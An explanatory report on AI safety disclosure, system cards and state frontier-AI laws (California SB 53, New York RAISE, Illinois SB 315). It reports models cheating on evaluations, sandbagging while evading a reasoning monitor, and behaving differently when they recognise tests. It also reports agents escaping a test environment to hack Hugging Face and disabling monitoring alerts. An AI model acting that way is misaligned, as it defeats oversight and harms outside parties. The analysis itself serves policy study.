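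OpenAI had the better excuse, since it already offered more capable models. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, but the public could already use it, and the label doesn't change the harm a model can do. No law required either company to publish a report, so critics could only complain. Each company decided for itself whether a report was due, as New York employers do under the hiring law.

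OpenAI and Anthropic now usually publish a system card when they release a major model. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when only a small group of partners could use the models, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July. Anthropic published one *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the day it released them. The two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a METR evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September, the day that model launched.

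A system card published on time can still contain errors. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first wrote that the only questions it had trained the model on from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, were the public training questions, when it had also trained on the public test questions. The error did not invalidate the reported scores, which came from a separate set of questions that Anthropic had not used in training. But readers often rely on such statements to judge whether a score is meaningful, and they can't check the statements without the training data.

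Anthropic also misquoted one of its own promises. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 at first described a commitment that covered all future models more capable than Opus 4.5. Four days after the card's first logged edit, Anthropic restored the original wording, which covered only future *frontier* models. That word can matter a great deal, since OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

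Anthropic and OpenAI log changes to their published cards, with dates, at the front of the cards. Without these logs, a reader who opened a card in October wouldn't know that its contents had been different in September, which was a problem with New York's hiring audits.

### Scoring what companies disclose

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton score each company on 100 indicators covering how it builds its model, how the model works and how people use it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the first edition, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third.

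| Edition | Companies | Scores out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The highest ranged from 47 to 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Average of 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Average of 40 |

Companies' average transparency score fell by 18 points between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford University (2025), but companies did not necessarily become more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators, made several old ones harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. Measuring the change in disclosure would require scoring the same companies against the same indicators in both years.

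The researchers concluded that openness depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had similarly found that the industry had no settled norms for transparency. The findings are not independent, because Bommasani worked on both, but the companies' changing ranks in the index support them.

A company could score well on the index even if its safety reports left out the dangerous result a regulator would most want to see. Many indicators have little to do with catastrophic risk, and the index measures what companies disclose, not whether it is true.

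### When an honest report has no usable number

A company can also publish everything it knows, on time, and still be unable to say how capable its model is. METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

OpenAI gave METR unusually good access to Sol, including its written reasoning and a version with its safety restrictions removed. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. A model cheats when it exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the task as intended, for example by finding the expected answer in a file. R&D World reports that METR's estimate depended on how it counted the runs in which Sol cheated.

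| How METR counted cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding the runs | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

Suppose, for example, that a test has ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours, and a model solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 30% of the tasks, so its time horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 70%, and its time horizon is above 20 hours. If the evaluators discard the cheating, it succeeds on three of six, which puts its time horizon at 20 hours but leaves only six tasks as evidence. METR had the same difficulty. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the cheating meant losing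 data from some of the most informative tasks.

Each rule has some justification. A model that cheated hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the run as a success overstates what it has demonstrated. But it might have done the task properly had it been unable to cheat, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. The lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. A company that reported only the 11.3 hours could badly mislead a regulator even though it had applied METR's standard rule correctly.

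The Astra card contains a similar problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which would give Astra about 86%. A company that published only the raw score could truthfully have reported that its model was below the threshold.

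Tests also become less useful as models improve. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. A perfect score can't show how much further the model's ability goes. The score may also be inflated, because some of the flaws were probably in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test that used only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

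The thresholds can be uncertain too. OpenAI introduced three new tests of whether Astra could help experts design dangerous biological agents, and Astra crossed none of their thresholds. But OpenAI says the thresholds were difficult to set. It based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them as it learns more.

Models can also recognise tests and may behave differently during them. Astra's written reasoning often mentioned being evaluated, so a low rate of bad behaviour might not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates it measured were not substantial evidence that Astra was either aligned or misaligned, given this awareness and the three-day limit on its testing.

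A model could hide its abilities. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI had asked for this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that Astra does it unprompted, but the company acknowledged that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

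### Confidential filing

These measurement problems would remain even if companies disclosed everything. When companies withhold useful detail, they often have a good reason, such as protecting trade secrets or not helping attackers. If OpenAI had published how Astra broke into a widely used browser, criminals could have copied the attack before the browser's maker fixed the flaw. OpenAI also kept secret the scenarios it uses to test safeguards against biological weapons. Each scenario involves a particular pathogen and kind of attacker.

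Confidential filing, which Charnock and colleagues propose, could address both concerns without much extra writing. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of its internal Safeguards Report, which contains the details that might help attackers. OpenAI could file that full report with a regulator. It has already shown its biological scenarios to a few trusted outsiders, and it previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities to the US government before launch. The government then asked it to start with a limited release, so confidential information can evidently influence a decision.

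Confidentiality has drawbacks, though. The body that receives the reports becomes a target for thieves and needs staff who can understand them. Outsiders cannot check the reports, and a company can use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result.

Requiring two versions of each report would reduce these last two problems. The company would publish a redacted version and give officials the full one, with a reason for each redaction. Officials could then check whether the redacted text contained a trade secret or something useful to an attacker. NHTSA already handles carmakers' crash narratives in much the same way.

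## California's frontier AI law and its first tests

California was the first US state to require safety reports from developers of frontier models. Its law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires much of what developers had reported voluntarily in system cards. The law faced its first test in February, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own frontier AI framework. It faced another in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked another company, apparently without triggering any duty to tell the state.

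### How the bill shrank

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, first wrote a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and be able to shut down their models in an emergency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 because he thought it could hold back innovation, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. He then convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed their recommendations.

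Legislators narrowed SB 53 as well, to answer its opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers' assessments of the models they use internally would go to the state in confidence, not to the public. Legislators also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, a change that became important in July 2026.

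Most of the law's duties depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

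### What developers must report

| Document | Who owes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a yearly review; material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more content from large ones | On or before deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
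| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Urgent warning of an incident that could soon kill or seriously injure someone | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |

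The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased models and manages the risk that a model will get round human oversight. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them, but it requires the company to follow the framework it has published. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification. The justification should make clear any change like the one Anthropic made to its threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

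Because breaking the framework is now illegal, employees who report a breach have more protection. SB 53 protects employees who take evidence of a breach to the attorney general, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed protections for contractors from the bill.

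A smaller developer's transparency report contains little about danger. It gives the model's release date, supported languages and kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions, along with the company's website and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and what else it did to follow its framework. Developers can meet the reporting requirement by including all the required information in a system card.

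This rule would have changed the arguments over late and missing cards in 2025. Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, but under SB 53 a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. The only exception is for third parties who get the model mainly to help develop or evaluate it, which would be hard to argue for a model open to the public. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Under SB 53, that would depend on whether OpenAI had used more than 10^26 operations to train it, including later fine-tuning. Outsiders would find this hard to check because OpenAI doesn't publish the figure even for GPT-6 Astra.

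A developer needs no transparency report for a model it uses only internally, so the quarterly summary is the state's main regular source of information on that model. The developer can set a different reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing. The summary must cover "any assessment" of risk from internal use, which means only assessments that exist. A company whose framework provides for few such assessments could therefore send very little and still comply.

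The incident report form is short. It asks for the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A company that learns more later "may" amend its report, whereas NHTSA requires carmakers to update theirs. Members of the public can report incidents through the same system, so a company attacked by an AI agent could itself report the attack to the state.

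Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They don't have to send that text to anyone, so an official who doubts a redaction has to ask for it or compel the company to produce it. The redaction clause doesn't cover the confidential filings, but these are summaries, so a company can leave out a detail without marking the gap.

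Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send. The law doesn't require anyone to review the quarterly summaries, and Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Cal OES may pass incident reports to other state agencies, the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The law has no matching clause for the summaries, so the attorney general, who alone can seek fines, may never see them.

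### The fine and the companies it misses

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish or send a compliant document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty.

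The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of a large company's revenue for the previous year, because a company counts as large only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue that year. The law has no daily rate, so a quarterly summary that arrives a year late could count as a single violation, while a clinical trial sponsor in breach for a year could in theory owe about $5.5 million. The total could still be large if a court treated each omission or each missed quarter as a separate violation.

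SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also produce transparency and incident reports and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine if they ignore these duties. This probably affects few companies, because training a frontier model is so expensive. But a start-up can raise the money from investors long before it has $500 million in revenue. And because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company can be well above that threshold for months before the fine applies to it.

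The attorney general might still be able to act against small developers under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place, so the state could argue that a small developer that hides an incident has acted unlawfully and so competed unfairly. The developer would probably reply that legislators chose to penalise only large companies.

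SB 53 also does not provide for routine inspections. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, did say in February 2026 that his office was expanding its in-house expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

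### GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model the company rated High for cyberattacks under its framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore the new law.

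According to Nolan, the framework requires special protections for models with High cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these protections.

OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards weren't required. In GPT-5.3-Codex's system card, it had written that they were needed only when High cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and presented the card's statement as a clarification.

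OpenAI's defence depends on both its reading of the framework and its assessment of the model. It must be right that the framework requires the safeguards only when a model has long-range autonomy as well as a High cyber rating, and that this model lacked such autonomy. If a High cyber rating alone is enough, OpenAI broke its framework regardless of the model's autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

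Critics attacked both parts. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

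The last point is hard for OpenAI to answer. SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition to the framework and then released the model legally. Putting the condition in a system card was not equivalent if it changed what the framework required, because readers of the framework would not have seen the change. If the framework had always implied the condition, the card only explained the framework, and OpenAI had nothing to republish.

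SB 53 excuses a false statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but that exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. Even if OpenAI honestly misread its own framework, it could still owe a penalty, though a court might consider the violation less severe.

Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors often have good reasons for such silence, but it meant that even after the first public accusation under the law, other developers didn't know how the state would interpret an ambiguous framework. When Bonta's office announced a subpoena to OpenAI that autumn, its press release discussed cybersecurity incidents and did not mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

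The case also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company can be fined for leaving out a particular safeguard it promised at a particular threshold, but a promise of "appropriate measures" is much harder to enforce. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little, since a company can choose and change its own plan and only has to follow it and be honest about it. This makes the law easy to obey, but the attorney general can enforce only what companies have chosen to promise.

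### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into the company's servers. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

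It seems to have done so voluntarily. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Politico reported that the breach fell outside the state's disclosure rules. The breach does not fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53.

| Kind of incident | What the law requires | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury | No, without an injury |
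| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, without mass casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | A frontier model escapes control and causes death or bodily injury | No, without an injury |
| Deception of the developer | A frontier model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

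The breach looks most like the second and third kinds. The definition of catastrophic risk covers three types of conduct, including cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, but the breach did not cause harm on the required scale. Under the same rule, a developer could lose control of a thousand agents without having to report it, as long as nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below the threshold.

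The fourth kind of incident requires no injury, and CalMatters leaves it out of its summary of the law. The model has to deceive its developer, and escaping through a flaw in a test environment isn't obviously deception. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, though this exception wouldn't apply if OpenAI's test of the agents measured hacking and not dishonesty towards OpenAI. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer judges first. A company that wanted to avoid filing a report could find a defensible reason under each of these conditions.

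In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That is closer to subverting the developer's monitoring than the earlier break-in at Hugging Face was, though the question of catastrophic risk remains. Outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed a report about either event, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

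The 15-day deadline is also weak because it starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and SB 53 doesn't directly require developers to monitor for incidents. A company with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and so has less to report. The state alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI has since admitted that it wasn't monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). By contrast, NHTSA's rule on "notice" covers crash data that a carmaker has received but not examined.

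### The investigation and the lawsuit

In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the breach, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) names no statute as the basis for the investigation and doesn't mention SB 53. It refers only to the industry's compliance with "California laws" and to companies' moral and legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a second-hand account of a Politico report, states that Bonta is watching the industry's compliance with laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights.

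The office was more precise when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. The front page of its complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and other coverage describe the same two claims. The front page doesn't cite SB 53, but the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices.

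The older laws offer different sanctions. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If SB 53 had required a report on each of the 80 and OpenAI had filed none, the maximum penalty would have been $80 million. A court might count violations very differently, for instance by the number of users OpenAI misled, and the profits OpenAI had to give up could exceed either figure.

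The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR notes is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. These weren't necessarily all cyberattacks, and no court has examined the claim. The state learned the figure through the attorney general's inquiry, months after the Hugging Face attack, and Bonta's office says it still lacks the details. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), describes OpenAI's response to the office's subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

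OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI has also published a technical report on the attack and commissioned an independent one. The state benefits from describing a defendant as secretive, and a company under investigation has reasons to limit what it hands over. Still, if a subpoena produced as little as the state alleges, officials can't expect to learn much about an incident from a four-item form.

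The suit is also some evidence that California is willing to act against a company its economy depends on. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI-related venture capital helped turn the state's budget deficit into a projected surplus, and about half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Private groups have sued as well. On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Only the attorney general can recover SB 53's penalty, so the nonprofits asked for a court order under the Unfair Competition Law. If courts allow such suits, enforcement won't depend entirely on the attorney general's priorities.

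### What a wider duty would cover

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

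The Hugging Face attack fell outside the law's incident duty because of the harm threshold. Some coverage suggests the reason was that the models were unreleased, but the duty already covers internal use, and the form includes a question about it. Under OpenAI's definition, the threshold would no longer exclude attacks on outsiders, and required monitoring would make it harder for a company to miss an incident by not looking. But an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without touching anyone else's systems would still fall outside OpenAI's definition, even though losing the ability to monitor a model may be a more serious warning than a small data breach.

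OpenAI's motives drew suspicion. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura thought costly monitoring could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, but accepted that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned in 2025 that young companies often can't afford compliance. Legislators could largely avoid this problem by applying the monitoring duty only to large developers, as they did with the quarterly summary.

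A low reporting threshold would also burden the state. The nonprofits' complaint refers to reports that companies were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar losses of control. If companies had to report every one within 15 days, Cal OES would need staff to separate harmless glitches from early signs of danger, and it could miss the worst cases among the rest. This is a reasonable argument for a short form and a quick first review, but a weaker one for waiting until someone is injured, when a report comes too late to prevent the harm.

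Newsom took up part of the problem in September, when he ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Their proposals, published in November, would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Widening the definition of a reportable incident requires a new law, because SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES the power to do so, and the yearly review it requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

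### The case for the law as it stands

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, gives the fullest defence of SB 53's approach. It begins by arguing that AI changes so fast that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, they design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, and the government checks their claims.

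A good argument for binding companies to their own plans is that legislators in 2025 didn't know which tests or safeguards would work best in 2026, and a detailed rule could have become obsolete within months. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute also shows a practical benefit. In 2025, critics of a missing system card could only complain, but in 2026 the Midas Project could cite a specific legal duty, and OpenAI had to explain how it interpreted the framework. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

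California's means of checking are much weaker than "trust but verify" implies. Legislators removed the independent audits from SB 53, leaving mostly summaries, redacted documents and a narrow class of incident reports. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that it hears enough about serious incidents. They know the law well but have a stake in it. Singer helped write the California report on which SB 53 draws, and other contributors have since moved to Cal OES and Anthropic.

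The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence against leaving the duty to report incidents as it is. If the purpose of the law is to learn about new dangers early, officials should hear about an autonomous attack that did limited damage, so they can study it while the stakes are still low. OpenAI's public announcement and later reports supplied much of this information anyway, but OpenAI decided when to publish and what to include.

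### The state's own reports

From January 2027, state agencies must also report. Cal OES must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from protected employees. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of who is covered, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company or model meets them. A one-off report on a public computing cluster is due only if the legislature funds the work. SB 53 sets no penalty for an agency that reports late.

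The Cal OES figures will be easy to misread. If the first report lists no critical safety incidents, companies might have had none, or they might have failed to report some. They might also have lost control of their models dozens of times without injuring anyone and still have complied fully with the law. A report that did list incidents wouldn't name the companies, so journalists couldn't easily compare it with the incidents they knew about.

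The law also doesn't require Cal OES to publish anything about the quarterly summaries, so legislators and the public may never learn whether every large developer sent one. Cal OES could probably publish how many developers owed a summary and how many sent it on time without revealing trade secrets, but it would first have to work out which companies the law covers.

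## Audits and supervising offices in New York, Illinois and California

California's officials have to determine for themselves which companies owe them safety reports, and no outsider has to check the reports. New York's law requires large frontier developers to register with a new supervising office, and Illinois's law requires them to hire an independent auditor every year. California has since passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

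| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must register | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

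### New York's RAISE Act

The law firm Davis Polk reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law more closely. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026.

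The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the same documents as SB 53: a frontier AI framework, transparency reports, summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and incident reports. It also uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident, so New York probably would not have required a report of the Hugging Face breach either.

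Most of the differences between New York's law and California's make New York's stricter. In New York, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The second trigger stops a developer from delaying the deadline by putting off its conclusion, although a developer that doesn't monitor its models may never learn the facts. A developer that wants to send its risk summaries less often than every three months needs the supervising office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to tell the state. The office must also consider passing the summaries to the attorney general, who in California may never see them.

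The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a court counted each missing summary as a violation, a company that skipped all four in its first year could owe $10 million, compared with $4 million in California. Nobody else can sue for a breach of the act, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so enforcement depends heavily on the attorney general's interest. Her office announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

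### Registration and the supervising office

The Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers, will run the scheme through a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Each large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with its identity, contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, information about its owners. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the ownership of a model or any other important detail changes. A company that fails to file, or files false information, can owe $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million.

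The register should still be useful, because DIGIT can tell when a registered company has missed the due date for a quarterly summary. From 2028, DIGIT must also publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents, and it may add anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could therefore publish how many registered developers sent their summaries on time.

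Unlike NHTSA's list of named carmakers, a register that companies join on their own initiative depends on each developer concluding that the law covers it. Outsiders often can't check how much computing power a developer used. A company as prominent as OpenAI is unlikely to go unnoticed, but a fast-growing start-up could, as could a foreign developer that doubts whether its models operate in New York. Smaller frontier developers don't have to register, although they must still make transparency and incident reports.

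New York's registration portal opened in November 2026 and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register, so it is too early to say whether they will comply. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register, and reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against those that don't.

DIGIT is also new. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, was appointed in September 2026 to oversee the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, though staff from elsewhere in the department were already working on it. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks.

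Large developers will each pay a proportional share of the cost of administering New York's disclosure rules, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. These fees give the supervising office, DIGIT, some income that doesn't depend on the state's yearly budget. Taking money from the companies it supervises is less of a problem for DIGIT than for a private auditor, because a developer that dislikes DIGIT's decisions can't hire a different regulator.

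The department also has what Davis Wright Tremaine calls broad rule-making authority, which it could probably use to specify how much detail a risk summary must contain. Changing the definition of a critical safety incident would be harder to defend in court, because that definition is in the statute.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. It largely follows the other two states' laws except on audits. A large frontier developer must retain an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). This duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company whose revenue first passed $500 million during 2028 would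 have to comply from around April 2029.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for its frontier AI framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test how well every new model answers questions about biological weapons before employees use it widely. An auditor could pick three models, ask for the test records and compare their dates with the logs of when employees got access. This would expose any test that staff ran late or skipped. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls such audits a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

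The audit is much less likely to reveal that a company promised too little. An auditor checking compliance with a framework can find that the company ran the test it described, even if the test was too easy or the danger threshold too high. Vague promises also remain a problem. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for that model. Access to internal documents would have helped, since they might have shown how OpenAI's staff read the framework before anyone accused the company of breaking it.

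A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so an auditor may often describe how a company handled models it has already replaced. This delay matters less for an audit of procedures than for a report on what a model can do, because a company's procedures usually change more slowly than its models.

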